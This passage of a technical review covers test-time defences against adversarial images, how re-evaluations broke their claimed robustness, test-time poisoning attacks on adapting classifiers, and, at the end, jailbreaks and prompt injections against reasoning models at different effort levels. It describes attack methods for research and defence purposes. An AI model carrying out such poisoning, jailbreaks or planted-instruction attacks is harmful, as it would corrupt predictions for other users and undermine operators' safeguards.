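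The separate soups did much better, but choosing them required labelled examples of each shift. For one set, images whose shape suggests one class and texture another, the researchers used all 1,280 images to choose the soup, so its score on that set may be inflated. Without that set, the lead over the four-network ensemble shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.2, which is still substantial. About 100 labelled images were enough to choose a good soup. Test-time adaptation needs no labels, but a few labels let the operator measure accuracy directly instead of relying on entropy.

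The best weights varied with the damage. As images became more pixelated, the best soups gave more weight to the network trained against $\ell_1$ attacks, and as JPEG compression became heavier, to the one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. To follow such changes, an operator has to store every ingredient and rebuild the network for each new setting. Rebuilding suits conditions that last for hours or days, while a mixed classifier can change its balance from one image to the next.

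The more recent *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to language models that solve mathematics problems. Longer fine-tuning makes a model's single answer more accurate, but earlier versions of the model produce more varied answers, so the method averages early and late weights to try to keep both strengths. On a set of competition problems, the averaged model was more likely to produce at least one correct solution in several attempts. Further training with reinforcement learning also reached higher single-answer accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged weights than when it started from either the early or the late ones. The experiments did not test resistance to attack.

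## Test-time defences against adversarial inputs

A mixed classifier or a model soup can withstand attacks only if at least one of its networks has already had adversarial training. Test-time defences try to make a finished model more robust by running extra computation, usually an optimisation, on each input. Croce and colleagues (2022) divide these defences into input purification, which changes the image before the model classifies it, and model adaptation, which changes the model's parameters or its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer).

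### Purifying the input

The anti-adversary defence is one of the simplest purifiers. It assumes that an attack works by lowering the model's confidence in the right class, and tries to raise that confidence again:

1. Classify the image and treat the top class $\hat y$ as if it were the true label.
2. Compute how the loss on $\hat y$ responds to each pixel.
3. Change the pixels to lower that loss, then repeat steps 2 and 3 once with the same label.
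4. Classify the changed image.

The defence's weak point is its first step, which takes the model's prediction as the correct label. Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats, and an attack on a photograph of a dog has lowered the "dog" logit from 1 to −0.5. The model now answers "cat" with 62% confidence. The defence takes "cat" as the label and lowers the logit further, perhaps to −6, so the model still answers "cat", but with 99.8% confidence.

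This defence can still look effective in a test. If it raises the logit of an unattacked dog image from 1 to 20, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit shrinks from 0.27 to about 0.000000002. Rounding can turn a gradient this small into zero, which stops PGD from working.

The defence's developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence. Images they optimised against the undefended model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

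### Correcting the activations

Closed-loop control, an example of model adaptation, assumes that the activations of ordinary images follow regular patterns and that an attack disturbs them. Before deployment, the defence finds a small set of directions that describe most of the variation in each layer's activations on clean images. It then processes each new image as follows:

1. Pass the image through the network and record the activations $h_i$ of each layer $i$.
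2. Find the nearest point to $h_i$ that the stored directions can describe.
3. Add an adjustable offset $u_i$ to each layer's output, and take several gradient steps on the offsets to shrink the distance between the activations and those nearest points.
4. Pass the image through the network again with the final offsets, and use that prediction.

Suppose two features are nearly always equal on clean images, and an attack has changed them from (2, 2) to (3, 1). The nearest point with equal values is (2, 2), so the ideal offset is (−1, 1) and the defence recovers the original activations. If the attack had moved the features to (1, 1), they would fit the usual pattern and the defence would not change them.

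The developers claimed about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, a quarter of the usual limit. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the offsets to zero. Croce and colleagues point out that the defence can also fail with non-zero offsets. They trained their own version and measured 34.5% robust accuracy against attacks computed on the undefended network, compared with 0% for that network alone. They then fixed the offsets the defence had chosen and computed gradients through the final pass only. This rough approximation cut robust accuracy to 9.5% with the same 20-step PGD attack and to 5.6% with AutoPGD.

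### Nine defences re-evaluated

Both defences are among the nine that Croce and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. All nine use an iterative procedure, seven use an additional network and three have randomised outputs. The attack limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$ except for closed-loop control. "Model alone" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defence, and the last column compares each defence's running time with that classifier's.

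| Defence | Changes | Reported | Re-measured | Model alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Activations | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255) | Activations | About 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | Input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Input | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Input | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
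| AID-purifier | Input | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Input | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Input | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The developers had overestimated robustness in every case, and four of the figures fell by more than half. Five defences started from a robust classifier. None of them improved its robustness, and SODEF, HD, AID-purifier and contrastive purification reduced it. Most of these measurements used about 1,000 images, so losses of one or two points are weak evidence of harm, while AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is clearer evidence. The measurements still rule out the gains of several points that the developers had claimed.

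A defence can weaken a robust model because the attacker can also manipulate the defence's optimisation. HD, for example, lowers the model's confidence in its first answer, on the theory that wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. But this can also push a correctly classified image over a nearby class boundary.

ADP made the largest real difference, giving a classifier with no robustness a robust accuracy of 33.7%. However, it needed 176 times the computation, and the best static models of the time exceeded 60% with no extra computation at inference. AID-purifier also seemed to help on SVHN, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a larger perturbation limit. A longer attack lowered that to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training alone gives more than 40%.

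### Why optimisation at inference misleads a test

An attack such as PGD needs the gradient of the whole system, including every step of the defence. Some steps have no usable gradient, and a long chain of steps can make the gradient vanish or explode, or require more memory to compute than is available. The usual workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass and substitutes a simpler function on the backward pass, often one that returns its input unchanged. This approximation can get worse as the defence takes more steps.

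The choice of approximation made a large difference in evaluating SOAP. SOAP looks for a change to the image that makes the classifier give similar outputs for two altered copies, and it repeats a five-step search at eleven size limits. When Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images, which pushed all of these images towards a wrong answer, robust accuracy fell from the reported 51.0% to 3.7%. ADP's developers had used BPDA although they could have computed the true gradient.

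Randomness also makes a defence harder to test. If the defence adds fresh noise on each run, a perturbation tuned to one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over many runs, 200 per attack step in the ADP test. But each run takes time, and the defence is already slow. An attack that takes one hour against an undefended classifier would take about three weeks against SOAP, so testers are tempted to use fewer steps or fewer images.

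The way attack software handles failed attacks can also make a defence look more robust than it is. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original image by default. This does not affect tests of a static model. But if a tester computes attacks on a robust static model and then tests a defence on the resulting images, most of the "attacked" images are clean. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the perturbed images even where the attack had failed.

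### Diffusion purification

More recent purifiers use diffusion models, networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. The purifier first mixes the attacked image with random noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The defence then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The value of $\alpha$ falls as the number of noising steps $t^*$ rises. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and pixels scaled from −1 to 1, an attack of 8 brightness levels becomes a change of 0.06 per pixel, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise should mask the attack but leave the object in the image recognisable.

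Operators can also adjust robustness by changing the number of noising steps. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified purifier, found that more steps steadily lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. An operator could therefore choose a balance between the two without retraining either network.

DiffPure, the best-known of these methods, originally appeared much more robust than adversarially trained networks. The original evaluation used a numerical solver to estimate gradients because storing every denoising step takes too much memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients directly through a process that removes the same noise in fewer steps. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. GDMP, a related method, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. *ADBM*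 later reported 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure, with 90.49% clean accuracy.

AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of DiffPure, which scored 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients. Lee and Kim therefore recommend using this form of PGD to evaluate diffusion purifiers.

These figures still depend on scoring each attacked image after a single random purification. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If purification fails on that image 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten submissions. Voting can help. If the system purifies the image 11 times and takes the majority answer, the same failure rate produces a wrong answer only about 0.03% of the time. But once the failure rate exceeds 50%, voting makes a wrong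 answer more likely.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the gradient code of all earlier tests. In some tests, rounding caused the gradient calculation to query the diffusion model at slightly different times from the purification. With corrected gradients and several purifications per image, the paper reported robust accuracy below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable to the 46.84% because here an image counts as misclassified if any of its purifications fails. But AutoAttack with the corrected gradients was considerably stronger than earlier attacks even when only one purification per image was scored.

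They also prove that an attack with accurate gradients steers the output of the diffusion model, itself a neural network, towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They therefore question whether a purifier always returns natural-looking images to the classifier.

Voting gave partial protection against attacks limited by $\epsilon$. To defeat it, Kassis and colleagues used smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels and are harder for noise to drown out. They limited these changes by how similar the image looks to the original, not by $\epsilon$, and report robust accuracy of about zero even with voting. *TARO* (2026) found the same weakness in two standard diffusion purifiers, which scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under this attack. It also reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust, but developers' evaluations of their own earlier defences were repeatedly too optimistic.

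### What a credible test requires

Croce and colleagues extend an earlier checklist for robustness tests to defences that change at inference. Their recommendations, with additions from the diffusion studies, amount to the following procedure:

1. Measure the robust accuracy of the underlying model alone, so that the defence gets credit only for what it adds.
2. Compute attacks on that model and pass them to the defence, including perturbed images that failed to fool the model.
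3. Try attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, and RayS, which uses only its labels.
4. Attack the complete system with correct gradients if possible. Otherwise, try several approximations, including a shorter version of the defence.
5. If the defence is random, average gradients over many runs, and score each image over many runs too.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and report the extra computation the defence needs.

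A one-step attack should not beat a longer one, and an attack designed for a defence should not do worse than one that ignores it. If either happens, the attack that should have been stronger is probably not working properly.

### Defending CLIP without retraining it

Since 2025, much of the work on test-time defences has focused on CLIP. Many operators use the published weights unchanged, so adversarial training is often impractical. In the usual test, a 100-step PGD attack at $\epsilon = 4/255$ reduces CLIP's average accuracy on eight specialised datasets from 61.4% to zero.

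R-TPT adapts test-time prompt tuning to attacked images. Instead of the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies, it minimises the average of the copies' separate entropies,

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} H(p_i)$$

where $S$ contains the copies with the most confident predictions. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival method, warns that copies on which the model is confidently wrong can still mislead it.

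TTC (test-time counterattack) defends against attacks by using PGD to change the image so that its features move away from where the attack put them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes the aim as reaching more reliable features. But moving features away from a wrong position does not necessarily move them towards the right class, as *ATAC* points out. TTC also appears to perform poorly against strong attacks. *TTP* (2025) measured its average robust accuracy at 6.8%.

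TTP (test-time padding) adds a border around the image and measures how far the features shift. A large shift suggests an attack. If TTP detects an attack, it optimises the border's pixels and combines predictions over several copies of the image. Otherwise, it skips both steps. On average, TTP scored 4.4 points higher than R-TPT.

AGC (adaptive geodesic correction) comes from some of the researchers behind TTP and uses no gradients at inference. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, take 32 copies of the image with random changes of perspective and average their features to get an anchor. They then move the original features towards the anchor, and possibly past it, by a fraction $\beta$ of the distance:

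$$\beta = 0.45 + 1.8\,d^{0.9}\,r$$

Here $d$ measures how far the original features are from those of the copies, and $r$ measures how closely the copies agree with each other, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a clean image with $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0.95$, $\beta$ is 0.67 and the features stop short of the anchor. For an attacked image with $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, $\beta$ is 1.32 and the features move past the anchor.

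The next table gives Li and colleagues' averages over the eight datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/16 network, and the time per image on an A100 GPU. CLIP alone takes 0.0057 seconds.

| Defence | What it optimises | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time per attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0057 s |
| TTC | The pixels | 58.9% | 4.5% | Not reported |
| R-TPT | The text prompt | 61.1% | 39.9% | 0.27 s |
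| TTP | A border around the image | 61.2% | 43.0% | 0.097 s |
| AGC | Nothing | 60.7% | 91.4% | 0.0091 s |

R-TPT therefore takes about 47 times as long as CLIP alone. TTP takes 17 times as long on attacked images but only 5% longer on clean ones, and AGC takes 60% longer on both. Averaging predictions over the changed-perspective copies without optimisation gave 42.7% robust accuracy, so much of the optimising methods' benefit may come from the copies.

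### What the attacker knew

All the robust accuracies in that table assume an attacker who has CLIP but doesn't know about the defence. This assumption is standard in the field. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) and *FPT-Noise* (2025) both state it, and *Beyond False Stability* defends it as realistic because CLIP's weights are public while an operator's defence need not be. The assumption may suit an operator who faces careless attackers, but it excludes the adaptive attack that defeated the earlier defences. Altered copies of an image also have an advantage in such a test, because the attacker optimised the perturbation for one exact image.

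AGC's results show another problem with the assumption. Its accuracy averages 91.4% on attacked images but only 60.7% on clean ones. On satellite images with a smaller network, it classified 93.4% correctly after the attack but only 30.0% before it. Li and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that PGD uses the true label to push the image's features away from the right class, so a defence that reverses the push can recover the label even when CLIP would misclassify the clean image. If so, the 91.4% measures how well AGC undoes one type of attack, and is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who aims for a particular wrong class or knows how AGC works.

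The best evidence on informed attackers comes from Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*. Their defence corrects CLIP's image features within a few directions, which it chooses by comparing the features of altered copies with those of the original. They measured it as taking 28% less time per image than R-TPT. They attacked three defences using gradients that pass through both the random copies and the optimisation. The table gives robust accuracy on flowers and textures.

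| Network and limit | Defence | Attacker unaware: flowers / textures | Attacker aware: flowers / textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ε = 4/255 | R-TPT | 44.6% / 32.8% | 0.0% / 2.1% |
| | TTP | 47.2% / 36.0% | 0.9% / 1.3% |
| | T-VSS | 50.6% / 37.4% | 4.0% / 7.2% |
| ResNet-50, ε = 1/255 | R-TPT | 51.9% / 33.5% | 25.8% / 23.1% |
| | TTP | 35.2% / 25.9% | 1.5% / 4.4% |
| | T-VSS | 54.0% / 35.5% | 40.1% / 26.7% |

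With the larger perturbations, an attacker who knows the defence can remove nearly all the robustness. At $\epsilon = 1/255$, R-TPT and T-VSS keep a useful part of their robustness. These figures are probably still too high, because the attack estimated each gradient from a single random run of the defence. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the three methods and doesn't cover TTC or AGC, so no published result here shows how either would perform against such an attacker.

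Some older defences have returned as baselines for CLIP. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that the anti-adversary defence raises robust accuracy on ImageNet from 0.6% to 37.1%. A method that only reinforces the model's first answer should not be able to do this. In the same table, the defence lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 89.3%, so it must be changing answers as well as confidence, perhaps because its steps are too large. The gain needs to be tested against an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

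### The case for adaptive defences

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but do not think these refute the whole approach. An adaptive network, unlike a static one, can respond to each input. Adaptation already works against natural corruptions, and the researchers see no reason in principle why it could not also help against attacks.

They also suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if the attacker had to do more of it than the defender. Suppose a defence takes 50 gradient steps per image and an attack on it takes 100 steps, each of which runs the whole defence. The attacker then needs about 5,000 gradient computations, while the defender needs 50. But the defender has to process every image, so if only one image in 1,000 is attacked, the defence performs 50,000 gradient computations for each attack. The attacker can also avoid most of this work by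 computing the perturbation on the undefended model, which was enough to remove SODEF's claimed gain. A detector like TTP's lets the defence skip clean images, which reduces the defender's computation, though an informed attacker can then try to fool the detector too.

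## How malicious test data can corrupt an adapting model

If a classifier adapts to its test data, an attacker can make it misread a photograph without altering that photograph, by submitting other images for it to adapt to. This is called test-time poisoning, after older poisoning attacks that corrupt a model's training data. If the classifier were frozen, the attacker would have to alter the photograph itself.

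### How one image affects another

Suppose a batch normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from the ten images in the current batch. One feature responds to dogs, and a user's photograph of a dog gives it a value of 3. The other nine images, from other users, give 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The batch has mean 1 and variance 1, so the dog's value normalises to $(3-1)/1 = 2$, a strong signal.

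An attacker now replaces an image whose value was 1 with one whose value is 21. The mean rises to 3, and the dog's value normalises to $(3-3)/\sigma = 0$. Later layers no longer receive any sign of a dog, although the dog's photograph is unchanged. In a batch of 200, one image has less influence on the mean, but several malicious images together can shift it at every normalisation layer.

Parameter updates give an attacker a second way to corrupt the model. Tent averages its loss over the batch, so every image affects the new scales and offsets, which the model then uses on later batches. Any distortion in these parameters lasts until the operator resets them, while distorted statistics affect only the current batch. An attacker could therefore try to cause the same collapse that long streams cause by accident.

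### Which deployments are exposed

Servers often process several users' images together for speed. This is harmless if the model is frozen, because stored statistics keep the predictions independent.

| Deployment | Can one user's images change another user's prediction? |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, including a conditional network or fixed mixture at a chosen setting | No |
| Adaptation to one image, with a reset before the next | No |
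| Shared service that takes statistics from each batch | Yes, within the batch |
| Shared service that also updates parameters | Yes, within the batch and afterwards |
| Separate adapting copy for each customer or device | Not between copies |

Transformers that normalise each image separately avoid the first route but not the second. Giving each user or device a separate copy of the model offers less protection if the system later merges the copies. This happens in federated systems, where many devices train their own copies and combine what they have learned. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a threat model for these systems. Someone who can place objects in front of a camera can also influence a model that serves only that camera.

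### An attacker who can read the batch

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) assumes a well-informed attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's exact parameters before each batch and can read, but not change, the other images in it. The attacker cannot see the training data and doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator uses.

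In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make the model assign a particular wrong label to one unaltered image in a batch of 200. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at medium severity, the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of attempts across six adaptation methods when ten images (5% of the batch) were malicious, and in 58% to 81% when five were. A smaller network on CIFAR-10-C was harder to attack, with success rates of 23% to 26% when 5% of the images were malicious and 83% to 93% when 20% were.

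With ten malicious images, these attacks succeeded 99.5% of the time even when the model only re-estimated its statistics. They succeeded 98.7% of the time with Tent, whose parameter updates did little to undo the damage. When the attacker aimed to increase errors in general, twenty malicious images raised the error on the rest of the batch from 47.8% to 79.0% with re-estimated statistics alone, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent.

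In most of these tests, the malicious images could look like anything, so a person or a filter might notice them. When Wu and colleagues limited the changes to $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attacker needed 32 images to succeed almost every time.

### A more realistic attacker

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an attacker is unrealistic, because an adapting model's parameters keep changing on the operator's server and users of a cloud service normally can't see each other's images. The paper instead assumes an attacker who knows only the model's architecture and initial parameters, sees only the answers to their own images, and has to share the stream with other users.

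The last condition also separates their work from *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), which degraded four adaptation methods without access to other users' data. Su and colleagues point out that the attacker in that paper submits all the malicious images before normal adaptation begins.

The table gives their error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity, with the malicious data spread evenly over the stream. Without adaptation, the error is 43.8%.

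| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack under the new rules | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the risk. The table supports this conclusion for CoTTA and ROID, which both average weights over time. But under the attacks that Su and colleagues designed for these restrictions, Tent made far more errors than the unadapted model, and EATA made slightly more. CoTTA was less secure on ImageNet-C, where a concentrated burst of malicious images raised its error from 62.5% to 72.4%.

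### Misclassifying only marked images

An attack that degrades every prediction, or pushes a whole class towards one label, may be easy to notice. Even without true labels, an operator can see that the model is predicting "cat" unusually often. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied an attacker who avoids being noticed this way by targeting only images with a trigger, such as a patch on a photographed object.

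They classify attacks by what the attacker knows and how selective the effect is. The table is based on their taxonomy and adds *R.I.P* (2024), which gives the attacker the least information.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Access to other users' images | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Exact current parameters | Yes | Change one image's label, or raise all errors |
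| *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* | Partial | No | Raise all errors |
| Su and colleagues | Architecture and initial parameters | No | Raise errors overall or within a class |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Architecture and initial parameters | No | Change the labels of images with a trigger |
| *R.I.P* | Only the answers to the attacker's own queries | No | Make the model collapse |

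Nguyen and Nguyen list Wu and colleagues' attack as affecting all images or a whole class, although its main version targets a single image. They reason that forcing one image towards a label also pulls similar images in the batch towards that label.

Across five adaptation methods and two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of marked images on ImageNet-C and 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C. Without the malicious images in the batch, the trigger produced the chosen label at most 4% of the time. On CIFAR-10-C, the frequencies of the predicted labels stayed close to normal, so monitoring them would probably not reveal the attack.

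Unlike Wu and colleagues' attacker, this one needs the trigger to appear in the victim's image. The malicious images must also reach the service in the same batch as that image.

### More robust statistics

Wu and colleagues tested stored statistics as a defence, since test data cannot alter them. They blended them with the batch's own statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, and gave the stored values a weight of $\tau$. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. The attack distorts later layers most, so they also tried using only stored statistics in the last few layers. Together, the two measures roughly halved the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images against an ordinary ResNet-50, with negligible loss of accuracy on corrupted images.

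*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. The paper proves that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median's movement is bounded as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. MedBN still computes the variance by averaging the squared deviations from the median, so malicious values can still distort the variance. The next table uses the dog photograph again and assumes, for simplicity, that the stored mean and variance are both 1.

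| Statistics used | Dog's normalised value, ordinary batch | With the malicious image |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mean and variance | 2 | 0 |
| Blend with τ = 0.6 | 2 | 0.31 |
| MedBN | 2 | 0.31 |
| Median for both centre and spread | 2 | 2 |

The last option looks ideal here, but Park and colleagues found that it substantially reduced ordinary performance. They therefore kept the averaged variance.

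On ImageNet-C with 10% malicious images, MedBN cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 97.8% to 0.4%. An attack on all predictions raised the error to 81.5% with ordinary batch statistics and 69.7% with MedBN. Without an attack, the error was 66.6% with ordinary batch statistics and 69.6% with MedBN. Press and colleagues measured an error of 82.0% for an unadapted ResNet-50. Compared with that, MedBN loses about a fifth of the improvement that ordinary batch statistics provide, and the attack on ordinary batch statistics removes nearly all of it.

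The protection weakens well before malicious images become a majority. On CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks succeeded 19% of the time when 20% of the images were malicious, and 38% of the time when 40% were. Nguyen and Nguyen also report that attacks on MedBN succeeded about 80% of the time when the malicious images were prepared on a model with ordinary batch normalisation. They argue that the median mainly keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient, the same problem that made several test-time defences look stronger than they were.

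### Limiting what the model learns

Other defences limit the model's updates. Su and colleagues added these defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation and tested them on CIFAR-10-C against two attacks. One attack uses images that leave the model very uncertain, and the other uses images that make it confident in a wrong class.

| Defence | Error, uncertain images | Error, confident images |
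|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Ignore high-entropy predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require agreement between altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the weights over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With all three, the error under attack is close to Tent's 19.7% error when it isn't attacked. The entropy filter does much less against malicious images that the model classifies confidently, and it failed in Nguyen and Nguyen's tests because their malicious images had even lower entropy than ordinary ones. Averaging the weights worked better at first, limiting their attack's success rate to about 13% with CoTTA. The rate rose to 41% after they made simple alterations to the malicious images, such as blurring and cropping, even though they had not optimised the attack against averaging.

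### Changing the base model or isolating each image

An adversarially trained base model is harder to poison. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues found that using one lowered the success rate of an attack with eight malicious images by about 80 percentage points, and re-estimating the statistics still improved the model's accuracy on corrupted images. But with 32 malicious images, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* reports that adversarial training prevented the damage from its attacks but reduced the model's ordinary performance.

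If a model adapts to each image separately and resets before the next, a malicious image can't affect its predictions for other images. However, adaptation then improves accuracy less. MEMO, which works this way, achieved only about 30% of Tent's improvement with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Adapting separately also doesn't protect an image that the attacker has altered directly.

### Reliability-guided ensembling

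In some streams the attacker alters many of the images that the model has to classify, and these images also distort its updates. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, address this case with SAFER, a wrapper for existing adaptation methods. For each batch it works as follows:

1. Make four randomly altered copies of each image. Every copy includes blurring or another filter that weakens fine detail, where much of an attack tends to lie.
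2. Compute the features of all five versions and measure how well each version agrees, on average, with the others across the batch.
3. Drop the version with the lowest agreement and weight the rest in proportion to theirs.
4. Return the weighted average prediction, and use it in the wrapped method's loss as well.

If the original has an agreement score of 0.2 and the copies have 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.25, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.25. SAFER computes the scores from the whole batch, so every image in the batch gets the same weights. This gives images another way to influence each other.

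Koziak and Guo prepared the attacks on a separate model, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The table shows average accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model is tested on a style that was not in its training data.

| Model | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Adversarially trained, no adaptation | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
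| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Tent is the most accurate on a clean stream but does worse than the unadapted model once half the images are attacked. SAFER prevents this but loses 0.8 points of accuracy on clean images. MedBN doesn't help, which is consistent with its proof, because attacked images are no longer a minority. JPEG compression provides most of SAFER's benefit without processing five versions of every image. The figures for half-attacked streams combine attacked and unattacked images, so they don't show how well SAFER protects users whose own images are unaltered.

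SAFER reduced accuracy on clean images more on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. Tent alone raised average accuracy there from 62.6% to 63.2%, but adding SAFER lowered it to 59.5%. An operator with a clean stream would therefore have done better to leave the model unadapted than to use Tent with SAFER.

SAFER's robustness also depends on the attacker not knowing about it. When Koziak and Guo attacked the paintings using gradients averaged over eight random sets of copies, accuracy fell to 6% or 7%, compared with more than 70% against an attacker unaware of SAFER. They present SAFER only as a defence against attacks prepared on another model.

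## Reasoning effort and written policies as controls in language models

A language model can use more computation on an input by generating more text before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to generate intermediate steps in tokens (words or pieces of words), then give an answer that depends on those steps. A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to process its instructions again or detect that part of the input is suspicious. The weights stay the same, and the operator controls only how much text the model generates.

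Budget forcing sets that amount directly. The software ends the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model would stop sooner, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue. Commercial models usually have a few effort levels instead. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has four, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

Attacks on language models usually have no limit like $\epsilon$, because the attacker can write any text. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get content the model should refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on another person's behalf.

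### Attack success falls as reasoning grows

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different amounts of reasoning. The simplest tasks were addition, multiplication and competition mathematics. The prompt told the model to ignore one marked passage, and the attacker could write anything inside it. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded.

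One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a second language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. In a third, the attacker used the model's weights to optimise the numerical vectors that represent the passage, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Stronger attacks succeeded more often at a given amount of reasoning. But for a fixed number of misleading examples, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The success rate also reached zero in most settings when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions.

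Nobody had trained the models against these attacks. More reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, so the operator doesn't have to give up clean accuracy to gain robustness, as they do when raising $\lambda$ in once-for-all adversarial training. However, it requires extra computation on every input.

Robustness did not always improve steadily with reasoning effort. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, attacks failed at very low effort, succeeded more often as effort rose, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the attacks failed at very low effort because a model that reasons very little can't carry out the attacker's instruction properly.

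They also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content policies, without telling them which of five effort levels the model was using. For each level, the testers collected 20 successful prompts, which the researchers then tried at the other four levels.

| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
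| Successes with 80 prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the last three percentages represent about 17, 16 and 15 successes, which is no real difference. Even at the highest level, a persistent person needed only about 23 attempts. The fall towards zero on arithmetic tasks therefore doesn't carry over to realistic policies.

### Unclear rules, and reasoning that is too short or too long

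This is partly because content policies are ambiguous. When an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every effort level. Many of the rephrased requests were for information with both harmful and legitimate uses, so answering them didn't clearly break the model's policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the policy to the law, since more time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case but doesn't fix loopholes in the law.

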